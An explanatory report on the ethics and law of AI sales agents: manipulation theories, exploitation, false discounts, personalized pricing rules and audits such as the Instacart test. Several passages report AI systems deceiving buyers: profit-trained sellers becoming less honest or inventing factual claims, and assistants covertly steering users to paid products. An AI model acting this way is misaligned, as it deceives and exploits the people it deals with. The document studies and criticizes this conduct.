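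Bluffing is easiest to defend when two people who know the custom haggle over a price and misstate only their own limits. The legal scholar Alan Strudler points out that such a false statement needn't be grounds for a lawsuit. Bluffing is much harder to defend when a shop has fixed prices, because the shopper makes no offers and can't bluff back.

### Three accounts of manipulation

A tactic can be wrong without being a lie. Philosophers have several theories of what makes influence manipulative, and each has trouble explaining some familiar examples.

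Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Anchoring fits this definition well, since few of the estate agents in Tucson named the list price as one of their main considerations. Nagging is the standard counterexample. A chatbot that asks six times whether you really want to disappoint the camera's owner hides nothing, but many people would call it manipulative.

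The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This definition fits a countdown clock that rushes a shopper into buying. But it also seems to cover influence that isn't obviously manipulative, such as a graphic photograph of a diseased lung, which may frighten a smoker without telling them anything new, or dressing up for a job interview, which is weak evidence of how someone will do the job.

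A stricter version, in which manipulation must bypass reasoning altogether, is instead too narrow. It excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, because their targets still think about what to do. Sunstein himself doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this account, a buyer's guilt about making a reasonable offer is a faulty emotion.

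Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle to explain. If a friend threatens to end the friendship unless you buy their camera, you may understand the situation perfectly. In 2025 Noggle answered that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. That may be true of someone who gives in to nagging. But if you value the friendship more than the money, buying the camera could be sensible, and the threat would still seem manipulative.

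### When a voluntary trade exploits someone

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. It doesn't require deceit, and it can leave both sides better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a lost hiker in the desert who meets someone selling water at $1,000 a bottle. The hiker gains by paying, but most people think the price is unfair.

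One explanation is that a fair trade splits the surplus equally, which would put the camera at $400. The mathematician John Nash reached the same figure by another route. He argued that rational bargainers would choose the price that maximizes the product of their gains:

*(500 − p) × (p − 300)*

If each dollar matters equally to both sides, the product of their gains is 100 × 100, or 10,000, at $400 and only 50 × 150, or 7,500, at $450. But the formula takes as given the lowest price the owner would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. If thieves robbed the owner, who now needs cash tonight and would accept $100, Nash's price drops to $300, and the buyer pays $100 less because of the robbery.

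The desert case is an even worse problem for the equal-split rule. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and pays $1,000 for the water, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, so the rule would imply that the hiker was exploiting the seller.

Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market. In such a market, neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. If similar cameras would sell for $400 in that market, $400 is the fair price, however badly this buyer wants one.

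John Locke drew a similar line in the 17th century between charging more because goods are scarce and charging more because one buyer is desperate. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faced the same market price. But he thought it unjust to charge a captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally cost £100.

Wertheimer's standard also condemns too much if we apply it strictly. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than they otherwise would, and that isn't unfair. Universities charge for knowledge that their students lack. An account of exploitation has to explain which kinds of pressure and ignorance matter, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

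In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) defends sellers who raise prices in an emergency. He argues that doing so isn't wrong, that laws against it aren't justified, and that it needn't reflect badly on the seller. Some of this view's appeal comes from a related puzzle. Someone with a spare generator does nothing wrong by staying home after a hurricane. If they drive to the disaster area and sell it at a high price to a willing buyer, both are better off, so it is hard to see how the sale could be worse than staying home.

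Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt that this argument works, because it would excuse nearly any price that a desperate person accepts. Even Zwolinski objects to demanding a stranded traveler's entire net worth for a rescue. The argument also applies only if the seller uses no fraud or coercion, so even if it justifies a high price, it doesn't justify lying about the reason for that price.

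### Seven sales tactics

These three accounts of manipulation lead to different verdicts on an AI seller's tactics. The table applies them to seven ways of selling the camera, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to defend. The verdicts follow from the definitions and aren't the philosophers' own.

| Tactic | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it create a faulty mental state? |
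|---|---|---|---|
| Opening at $600 | Partly, because buyers see the number but may not notice its pull | Partly, because buyers can still weigh it | Only if buyers take it as evidence of value |
| Planning concessions that lead to a high midpoint | Yes, because buyers can't see the plan | Partly, because it relies on a habit of returning concessions | Yes, an unwarranted sense of obligation |
| Citing higher shipping costs but omitting larger savings | Yes | Not strictly | Yes, a false belief about the seller's profit |
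| Choosing the opening price from the buyer's browsing | Yes | Partly | Only if the buyer assumes that everyone sees the same price |
| Inventing a rival bidder | Yes | Not strictly | Yes, a false belief |
| Inventing a cost increase | Yes | Not strictly | Yes, a false belief |
| Showing a false "was $480" tag | Yes | Partly, because the pleasure of a bargain can distract from the camera's value | Yes, a false belief |

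The last three tactics are the easiest to judge because each gives the buyer a false belief that the buyer can't easily check. A strict bypassing account doesn't cover the invented bidder or the invented cost, because a buyer who believes in them may still reason well from a false premise. This gap is a weakness in the account and doesn't excuse the seller. Sunstein's looser wording can cover both, since nobody can deliberate properly with made-up facts.

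Carson's defense of bluffing doesn't justify these tactics either. It covers statements about what the seller would settle for, not about facts such as whether another bidder exists, what the camera cost or what it used to sell for. The false tag is the hardest to excuse, because the shopper may not be haggling at all.

A high opening offer is at the other extreme. The seller states no falsehood, and anyone who haggles knows that asking prices leave room to come down. Somebody has to name a number first, but that alone doesn't prove that the choice of number isn't manipulative. Bumping into people is unavoidable on a crowded subway car, but this doesn't entitle you to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The $600 opening is justified because the buyer understands the custom and can answer with a low offer.

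The accounts disagree more sharply about the planned midpoint. By the standards of poker it is skilled play, and the buyer could accept any of the offers along the way. But a seller who comes down from $600 to $470 is mostly giving back what it added to its opening price. Under Noggle's account, the buyer's feeling of owing something in return is a mistake that the seller intended to cause. The tactic is easier to justify when the buyer is a professional dealer, who knows it well, than when the buyer is someone choosing their first camera.

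Sherwood wouldn't call the selective cost story a lie, because he limits lying to false statements. He calls true statements that create a false impression "paltering", and accepts that they can do as much damage as lies. Carson knows of no serious argument that sellers must reveal their bargaining position, so the shop could have kept quiet about its costs. But a shop that cites its costs as a reason to pay more invites the buyer to rely on that information, so it has much less excuse for leaving out the cost facts that support a lower price.

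The opening price based on personal data is the hardest case. Suppose a seller offers a camera to one shopper at $460 and to another at $600 because the second has searched for it for months. If $600 is acceptable as an opening offer to everyone, it isn't obvious why it becomes wrong when the seller shows it to one person. On Noggle's account, showing it to one person differs from showing it to everyone only if that person assumes that everyone sees the same price. On the hidden-influence account, the difference is large because the shopper can't easily find out that the seller chose the price for them.

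Locke's captain also suggests a distinction between distress and wealth. Charging someone more because their only camera broke the day before a trip uses their distress against them, while charging someone more because they seem rich doesn't, and may fund a lower price for somebody else. But a system built only to predict what each shopper will pay doesn't need to distinguish distress from wealth.

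Exploitation can occur anywhere in the table, because it depends on the final price more than on the tactic. Suppose a seller invents a rival bidder to persuade a buyer who was holding out for $380 to pay the competitive price of $400. The price is fair, but that doesn't excuse the manipulation. If the seller instead charges a desperate traveler $500 and says openly that it is taking advantage of the rush, it has hidden nothing but may still be exploiting the traveler.

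### Does it matter that the seller is software?

The poker comparison assumes that the players face similar risks. A private owner who overplays a bluff may lose the only buyer and have to keep the camera. A retailer's AI seller that loses one sale has thousands more and can learn from the failure, while the shopper has one conversation to work out what the seller is doing.

Software can also find advantages too small for a person to notice. Suppose a phrase adds $2 to the average price of a camera, while prices otherwise vary by about $40 from sale to sale. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require roughly 6,300 sales with the phrase and 6,300 without it. That is too many for a shop assistant to learn the effect from experience, but a large retailer could run the test in weeks. Over a million sales, the phrase would bring in an extra $2 million without costing any buyer enough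 to complain about.

One objection is that AI sellers differ from skilled human sellers only in degree. A car dealer sells hundreds of cars, knows the market far better than the customer, and guesses a budget from the customer's clothes and old car. Dealers refine their lines over a career, and large chains train their staff from scripts. Technology has helped buyers too, through price trackers and agents of their own, and the participants in Porat's experiment outwaited a pricing algorithm. If a dealer may open with a high price, it seems arbitrary to forbid software from opening with the same one.

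This reply works for the high opening offer. It also shows that inventing a rival bidder is equally wrong for a human or an AI seller, although software can tell the lie to more people. It is less convincing for personalized anchors, because differences of degree matter in the theories themselves. Whether influence counts as hidden depends on how easily the target could notice it. A customer can see a dealer looking at their shoes, and can ask what a neighbor paid. Few shoppers know what a website has inferred about them, and if every visitor sees a different price, there may be no common price to ask about.

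The argument that buyers accept the risk of a bluff fails here. People accept that risk only if they know that bluffing is customary, and no such custom exists yet for prices based on browsing records. This objection would be much weaker if shops told people plainly how they set each opening price.

Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, such as leading the target astray. An algorithm that tries many versions of a sales page and keeps the one that sells most may have no such intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sets out several responses, including dropping the need for intent, denying that software manipulates anyone, and saying that it manipulates in a looser sense.

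Michael Klenk's account avoids the problem better. He thinks a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. An AI seller rewarded only for profit fits that description closely, because its reward doesn't depend on how it makes the sale.

It may be simpler to ask what the company should have known. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that someone exploits another person only if they gain unfairly and either believe that the gain wrongs that person or are at fault for not believing it. So a company couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that its software has no beliefs. Experiments have found that rewarding an AI seller for profit can make it less honest, so a company that trains one this way and never checks what it tells customers is at least careless.

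### An assistant that seems to be on your side

In all seven tactics, the buyer knows who the seller is. A shopping assistant can influence people more deeply, because they may think it works for them. People don't expect to bluff their own adviser or be bluffed by one, so the poker defense doesn't apply. Some philosophers hold that manipulators hide their intentions more than their methods, and this is a clear example, because the shopper can read the whole recommendation without knowing that it is meant to sell a particular camera.

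*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) argues that AI shopping agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty. It describes research from the University of Washington and Princeton in which most models steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, even when an identical alternative was half the price. Some also recommended payday loans or did not disclose that a placement was paid for.

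Owens and Law also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. They treat that figure as a minimum, but it doesn't show that Sparky caused the difference. People with longer shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help.

One proposed remedy comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A real estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Under the same rule, an AI travel agent would have to find the cheapest flight that met your needs rather than the one that paid its maker the biggest commission.

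Companies might object that they can't guarantee loyalty in systems they don't fully understand, but Owens and Law reply that this is a reason not to release the agents rather than a reason not to regulate them. Their reply is persuasive for an assistant that steers people towards whoever pays, since a company can choose not to take the payments or not to reward the steering. It is less persuasive if it means that agents must be perfect, because Owens and Law accept that human agents make mistakes too, and the law requires those agents to be loyal and take reasonable care.

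It is harder to say which assistants should owe the duty. A clerk in a camera shop works for the shop, and customers know it. A chatbot on the shop's own site could be in the same position if it made its role equally clear. An assistant that offers to search every shop for the camera that suits you best presents itself as your agent, and the case for holding it to that role is strong. Sparky falls in between because it openly belongs to Walmart but talks like a personal helper.

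A label disclosing who pays the assistant is a milder remedy, but in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, buyers rarely detected steering and labels did little to reduce it. These findings support a duty that limits what the assistant may do, in addition to requiring disclosure. But commissions may pay for assistants that people now use for free, so an assistant bound by this duty might have to charge a fee.

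A loyal assistant can also be bad at bargaining. Owens and Law mention a viral video in which someone asked an AI assistant to buy a loaf of bread for $5, and it politely negotiated a price of $400. An assistant that bargains this badly could cost its user as much as one that secretly worked for the seller.

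## Which of these practices does the law forbid?

The law is strictest about false factual claims. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a shop may not advertise an invented past price, whether a person or a program wrote it. Sellers who bluff about the lowest price they would accept usually go unpunished, and a high opening offer is legal. The most contested practice is basing prices on personal data, which American states began restricting only recently.

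A company can't avoid these rules by blaming its software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but liability under American and European consumer law also depends mainly on whether a claim is likely to mislead buyers, not on whether anyone meant to deceive them.

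### Invented discounts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gives its view of fake discounts in its Guides Against Deceptive Pricing (16 CFR Part 233). Under the guides, a shop can advertise a "was" price only if it openly offered the product at that price, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period, though it needn't have sold any. In the guides' example of a fake discount, a retailer who normally charges $7.50 for a pen asks $10 for a few days, then advertises "were $10, now only $7.50". The camera shop that raises its price from $400 to $445 just before taking off 10% is doing the same thing.

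A manufacturer's list price can also mislead if hardly anyone in the area charges it. The Amazon sellers who displayed a list price while raising their own price therefore complied with the guides only if a substantial number of sales were at about the list price.

The guides aren't binding, so the FTC must still prove in each case that a seller broke the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court made that easier in a 1965 case against Colgate-Palmolive, when it described false "reduced" prices as deceptive even if the product is worth what the buyer pays. A shop therefore can't defend a false "was $480" tag by showing that the camera is worth $450. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes the Court's description.

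"Reasonably substantial" has no fixed length, but the EU rule sets a minimum period. Since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction must state the lowest price it charged over at least the 30 days before it. Member states can make exceptions for perishable goods, new products and discounts that increase in stages.

In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a shop must calculate an advertised percentage discount from its lowest price of the previous 30 days, and that the same applies to slogans presenting a price as a bargain. Some shops had printed that lowest price in small type and calculated the discount from a higher one. The German supermarket Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29 with a large "−23%", measured from its most recent price of €1.69. The small print gave the 30-day low as €1.29, so under the ruling there was no discount. Aldi Süd also called pineapples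 at €1.49 a "price highlight", although they had cost €1.39 within the same period.

The rule covers only physical goods, so it doesn't apply to the downloadable photography course. It also doesn't apply to a manufacturer's recommended price that the shop clearly identifies as such. The general EU ban on misleading practices still covers both. A seller can also comply with the rule while raising the reference price. It could charge €480 for a month, sell few cameras, and then truthfully announce a cut to €400. An AI seller that plans ahead might learn to do this whenever the advertised discount would add more profit than the seller loses in the slow month.

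The UK bans misleading price claims under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 but has no 30-day rule. Since April 2025, its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

American law on false discounts is decades old, but Consumers' Checkbook found them routine at about half the retailers it followed. This suggests that the problem is weak enforcement more than a missing rule.

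### Boasts, bluffs and invented bidders

Puffery is sales talk so vague or exaggerated that the law assumes no reasonable buyer relies on it. In 2000, a US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. EU law also allows exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally.

The puffery defense fails once a claim becomes specific enough to rely on. In 1892, the maker of the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a supposed flu remedy, told an English court that its promise of £100 to any user who caught influenza was a "mere puff". It lost, partly because the same advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

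The watch-case pitches in El and Zou's experiment included "high-quality materials," which is probably puffery, and "soft silicone," which is a factual claim that a court could find false. Training on what customers preferred produced both, so a company can't assume that its AI seller will stick to puffery.

Sellers who lie about their reservation price often avoid liability for a related reason. To win a fraud case in most US states, a buyer must show that the seller misstated a material fact and that the buyer reasonably relied on the misstatement. Courts tend to treat "I can't go below $450" as a bargaining position that an experienced buyer wouldn't take at face value. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie about material facts. But the official comment similarly says that people don't ordinarily take statements about price estimates or acceptable settlements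 as statements of material fact.

Another reason the law has tolerated lies about a seller's limit is that the limit can change during the conversation, so a court would struggle to determine what it was when the seller spoke. This reason is weaker for an AI seller whose prompt contains a written $300 floor. Consumer law may also be stricter than the law of fraud, because a shopper who has never haggled with a chatbot could reasonably believe it when it calls $450 its lowest price. Courts have not yet settled how far this tolerance extends to AI sellers.

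Inventing a rival bidder is riskier for the seller. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had persuaded the tenant to sign a more expensive lease by falsely claiming to have a better offer for the premises. A claim that another bidder exists is a claim of fact, which the buyer usually can't check.

EU and UK law also ban some sales tactics outright, so nobody has to prove that they changed a buyer's decision. A trader may not falsely say that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force a quick decision. FishBargain's randomly chosen urgency messages could break that rule if a European shop used them. A trader also may not tell consumers that its job or livelihood depends on the sale, even if this is true. That ban covers businesses, so a private owner selling one camera could still say they need the money, but a company that supplied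 the bargaining agent might be held responsible if the agent said it for them.

### Prices set from personal data

No general rule in the United States or the EU requires a shop to charge everyone the same price. Most newer laws require disclosure or restrict personalized pricing in particular markets.

| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Online sellers must say when automated decision-making personalized a price | In force since May 2022 |
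| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Requires a label next to prices an algorithm sets using personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland and New Jersey laws | Restrict the use of shoppers' data to price groceries | Enacted |
| Connecticut law | Restricts it across a broader range of retail | Enacted |
| FTC policy statement | Would treat undisclosed personalized pricing as a likely violation where buyers don't expect it | Proposed in August 2026 |
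| New York's One Fair Price Act | Would ban individual prices based on personal data | Passed in June 2026, with a December 31 deadline for the governor |
| California's AB 2564 | Would have banned them for retail goods | Failed in August 2026 |

New York requires personalized prices to carry the label "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurers, other regulated financial firms and some transport services that price trips by location are exempt (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed, but shoppers can't sue under the Act (BCLP, *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*). The Act requires the disclosure to appear in the same medium as the price and at the same time (statute text in AGORA, an archive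 of AI laws). A chatbot that quotes a personalized price would therefore have to include the label in the chat.

Retailers challenged the law before it took effect. The National Retail Federation argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that stores use such algorithms to save customers money, and called the label misleading and ominous. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, finding the label a reasonable way to inform shoppers, as Dabo (2025) reports in *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*. The federation appealed, New York filed its *Brief for Appellee* (2026) in February, and the appeal still appears to be pending.

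The retailers have a point about the wording, because the same sentence appears whether the algorithm used your data to give you a coupon or to charge you more, and it doesn't identify which data mattered. The FTC proposes fuller disclosure where buyers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. The business should disclose that the price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data. Calling the price "specially selected" would probably mislead buyers, but it would probably be enough to say accurately that the price reflects your estimated willingness to pay, based on your past purchases through the same account.

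The proposal rests on two existing tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC reasons that people who don't know a price is personalized can't open a private browser window, go to another shop or decline to buy.

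One of the FTC's examples is a personalized form of fairness framing, in which a shopper believes a price is a reward for past purchases when it is actually a higher price based on their income or where else they shop. Other examples involve desperation, such as a hotel that charges a guest more because it infers from its data that they are traveling to a funeral, or a retailer that charges a recent crime victim more for a security camera. These resemble Locke's captain in distress. But the FTC objects to the concealment in these cases, and takes no position on whether some personalized prices would be unfair even if fully disclosed.

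The FTC's proposed policy statement on personalized pricing would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove each violation. The public comment period closed on September 18, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). In October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information about how they use personal data in pricing.

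Neither New York nor the FTC has shown that such disclosures change what people buy. A price label may work better than the "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested, because a shopper who sees it can compare prices elsewhere.

### The case for bans and the case against

Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, including measures on algorithmic and personalized pricing (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, 2026). California nearly passed a broad ban, AB 2564. The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 21, and the Senate passed it 22 to 14 (LegiScan, *CA AB2564*, 2026). The Senate voted on August 31, the last day of the session, and the Assembly did not approve the Senate's changes by the midnight deadline (Gizmodo, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's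 Desk*).

The California Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026), a legislative analysis of the bill's April version, shows how the bill's drafters tried to protect discounts. Shops could still offer lower prices to students, older people or loyalty members if they published the conditions and gave the discount to everyone who met them. The discounted price had to be verifiably lower than a genuine, widely available price. Without that requirement, a shop could raise everyone's list price and give most people a "personal discount", combining a false reference price with a personalized price. State senator Catherine Blakespear warned about this tactic during the debate.

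Supporters of the bill pointed to an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. More than 400 shoppers in four cities checked prices, and nearly three quarters of the items had different prices for different people. A dozen eggs from one Washington supermarket cost between $3.99 and $4.79. The investigation shows that shoppers can unknowingly pay different prices for the same item, but it is weak evidence of personalized pricing, because Instacart said it had assigned people to groups at random. New York's label requirement wouldn't cover a random test that used no personal data. The April version of AB 2564 would have banned such tests online.

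The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California legislators there was no conclusive evidence that companies used personal data to charge individuals more. In its view, a shop that tried would lose customers to a competitor. An FTC staff report in January 2025 found that suppliers of tools that can tailor prices had at least 250 clients, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those clients raised prices for individuals. Competition also protects people less when they are in a hurry or have no other shop nearby.

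Economic theory doesn't settle the dispute, because a ban on personalized prices can hurt buyers or protect them, depending on how many would pay the higher price. Suppose 50 of the camera shop's customers would pay up to $480 and 50 up to $380, the shop's floor is $300, and it always prices $10 below a group's limit. With one price for everyone, it earns $8,500 above its floor by charging $470 and $7,000 by charging $370, so it charges $470 and half the customers go without. Personalized prices let the second group buy at $370 and harm nobody, since the first group pays $470 either way. If only 30 customers would pay up to $480 and 70 up to $380, the shop earns more with a single price of $370. Personalized prices then cost the 30 customers $100 each and bring in no new buyers.

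Evidence from a European ride-hailing platform is similarly mixed. Gilman (2026), in *Fine Print for Every Price*, cites estimates by Buchholz and colleagues that 62.5% of riders would be better off with personalized prices than with uniform ones. Average prices would fall slightly and the market would grow by up to 7.6%. But riders as a whole would lose a little, because those least sensitive to price would pay more. Gilman, who used to work at the FTC, argues that such findings don't justify presuming that undisclosed personalized pricing is illegal. The findings weaken the case for a general ban, but they are less useful as an argument against disclosure, unless disclosure makes companies drop discounts that most riders like.

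Some research that industry supporters cite concerns a different practice. Berman and Zhao studied nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, covering more than 2 million products, and found that pricing algorithms can lower prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn't the Enemy Consumers Think It Is*, the algorithms led sellers to bid less for advertising, and the savings reached buyers. This happened where shoppers compared few products, but the algorithms could raise prices where shoppers compared more, as with electronics. The study is a good reason not to ban algorithmic pricing altogether, but it doesn't show that buyers gain when an algorithm sets prices based on who they are.

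New York's One Fair Price Act would let prices follow demand but not depend on a consumer's personal data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) adds that shops could keep group discounts and traditional loyalty schemes if they disclosed who was eligible and treated all eligible customers alike. The home decor retailer's personalized coupons would probably not qualify. Critics see this as a ban on saving money, while supporters might reply that the retailer could give everyone the same coupon.

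Bans may also violate the First Amendment. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law that bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents. She held that the software's price recommendations were commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. She called it a "close call". Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, thinks the One Fair Price Act could be vulnerable to the same argument.

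### Manipulation as such

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation by software. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if it meets several conditions:

- **Technique:** It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Material distortion:** Its aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
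- **Significant harm:** The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can't escape the ban by saying that it only wanted more sales, because the effect can count as well as the aim. The European Commission also recognizes in its guidelines that an AI system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

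The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the tactics in this field. If a chatbot invents a rival bidder and the buyer pays €450 for a camera instead of €400, the technique is deceptive and may have changed the buyer's decision, but a €50 loss is unlikely to be significant harm. Persuading someone to take out a ruinous loan could cause significant harm. The article also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add up small losses across a million customers, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

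For everyday sales, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more useful because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise take. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group in particular, the test is its likely effect on the average member of that group. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgment also counts as aggressive if it distorts their decision. This might cover the funeral traveler, but probably not someone whose camera broke before a holiday. UK law has similar tests.

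The "average consumer" standard is hard to apply to an AI seller that behaves differently with each person. A tactic that misleads only 5% of shoppers may look harmless on average, even though the software has learned to use it on those shoppers.

The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill some of these gaps. After a 2024 review of EU consumer law, the European Commission began work on new rules about manipulative design, unfair personalization and misleading online prices, and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must approve any proposal before it can bind sellers.

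### What a seller may still do

The law allows the camera's seller to open at $600 even if it would accept $300. An offer isn't a claim about value, and consumer law generally doesn't require a seller to justify its price or ask a reasonable one. During emergencies, however, most US states restrict steep price increases on essential goods, which could include snow shovels after a declared disaster.

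Telling buyers only about the costs that rose is usually lawful but less safe. If the camera shop cites higher shipping costs but leaves out a larger fall in its wholesale price, "We've raised our price because shipping costs more" is hard to challenge if shipping really was the reason, but "Our costs have gone up" is false because they have fallen overall. Even the first statement carries some risk. A US appeals court held in 1950 that telling "less than the whole truth" is a well-known method of deception, and EU law bans factually correct statements that deceive buyers about how a seller calculates a price. A buyer would first have to find out about the wholesale price, then show that knowing about it would probably have changed their decision.

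An engineered midpoint carries less legal risk for the seller than a bluff or a cost story, because the seller can lower its price in planned steps without making any claim about its costs, its limit or other buyers. No general rule requires concessions to be sincere, and planning them in advance is not illegal. A regulator who read the transcript would find only a series of falling offers that the buyer was free to refuse.

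## How could regulators and evaluators detect exploitation?

An investigator can watch an AI seller from outside, test it before release, or examine the company's own records. Watching from outside works best for detecting false discounts and prices that differ between shoppers. Only a controlled test can measure how much surplus buyers lose, because a real shop's customers seldom reveal the most they would have paid. An investigator usually needs the company's records to find out why two shoppers saw different prices.

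### Checking discounts against price histories

The simplest audit records a product's price every day, along with any "was" or list price beside it. If the camera is tagged "was $480" but its price has been $400 for six months, the tag is false. Under the EU rule, the auditor only needs the lowest price of the previous 30 days. Consumers' Checkbook used weekly checks of this kind to find false discounts.

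To check a discount from a shop's own earlier price, an auditor needs a record of prices from before the sale began. That record alone would not flag a shop that charged $480 for a camera for a month, sold hardly any, and then truthfully advertised a cut. To check a discount from a manufacturer's list price, the auditor needs to know what other shops charge.

Software makes detection harder in two more ways. An automated price checker records only the price the shop shows it, and other visitors may see a different price. And if a chatbot tells a buyer that a camera "usually sells for $480", the claim appears only in that private conversation, not on a public page.

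### The Instacart test

Auditors can test whether people see different prices by having many of them look at the same goods at the same moment. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, did this with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union in the Instacart investigation that supporters of California's bill cited (*Same Cart Different Price*, 2025).

In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests covering three Safeway and two Target stores. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Researchers helped everyone put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. Volunteers chose in-store pickup or entered the store's own address, so the distance to their homes couldn't affect the price. They took screenshots and stopped before paying. After discarding incomplete or incorrect submissions, the researchers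 analyzed the remaining 193.

74% of items had more than one price. For these items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above it. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total. Shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item.

The researchers estimated that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of Instacart's figure for annual grocery spending. That is roughly the gap between always seeing the lowest total and always seeing the highest. A household that moved between groups would lose less.

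The comparison prices varied too, even when everyone saw the same sale price.

| Item | Sale price for everyone | "Original" prices shown | Apparent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz ketchup, Washington, D.C. | $4.99 | $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 | 6% to 11% |
| Saltine crackers, Seattle | $3.99 | $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69 | 33% to 40% |

Gardner and Gedye (2026) call this "fictitious pricing" in a presentation also titled *Same Cart Different Price*. They may be right, but screenshots from a single moment can't prove it. If Instacart had been charging the groups different regular prices, each "original" price could have been true for the people who saw it. A price history for each group would settle the question. The test also can't show whether the bigger discounts sold more crackers, because nobody bought anything.

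The test also found no evidence of personalized prices. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and, at the Target stores, how often they used Instacart, and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. This fits the company's statement that it assigned people to groups at random, although with only 193 people spread over five tests, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Instacart did acknowledge that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts.

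Gardner and Gedye also point to patents for Instacart's pricing software that mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. A patent is evidence of what a system could do, so a regulator would still have to find out how Instacart actually set prices.

The audit still had an effect. The FTC told CBS News that it was "disturbed" by what it had read, but wouldn't comment on any investigation. Within weeks of the press coverage, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform and repeated that the tests had never used personal data.

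### Changing one cue at a time

An auditor who suspects personalized pricing can create pairs of accounts that differ in a single cue. For example, the auditor might search for cameras for a month on only one of the accounts. The auditor then uses both accounts to request a price at the same moment and compares the quotes.

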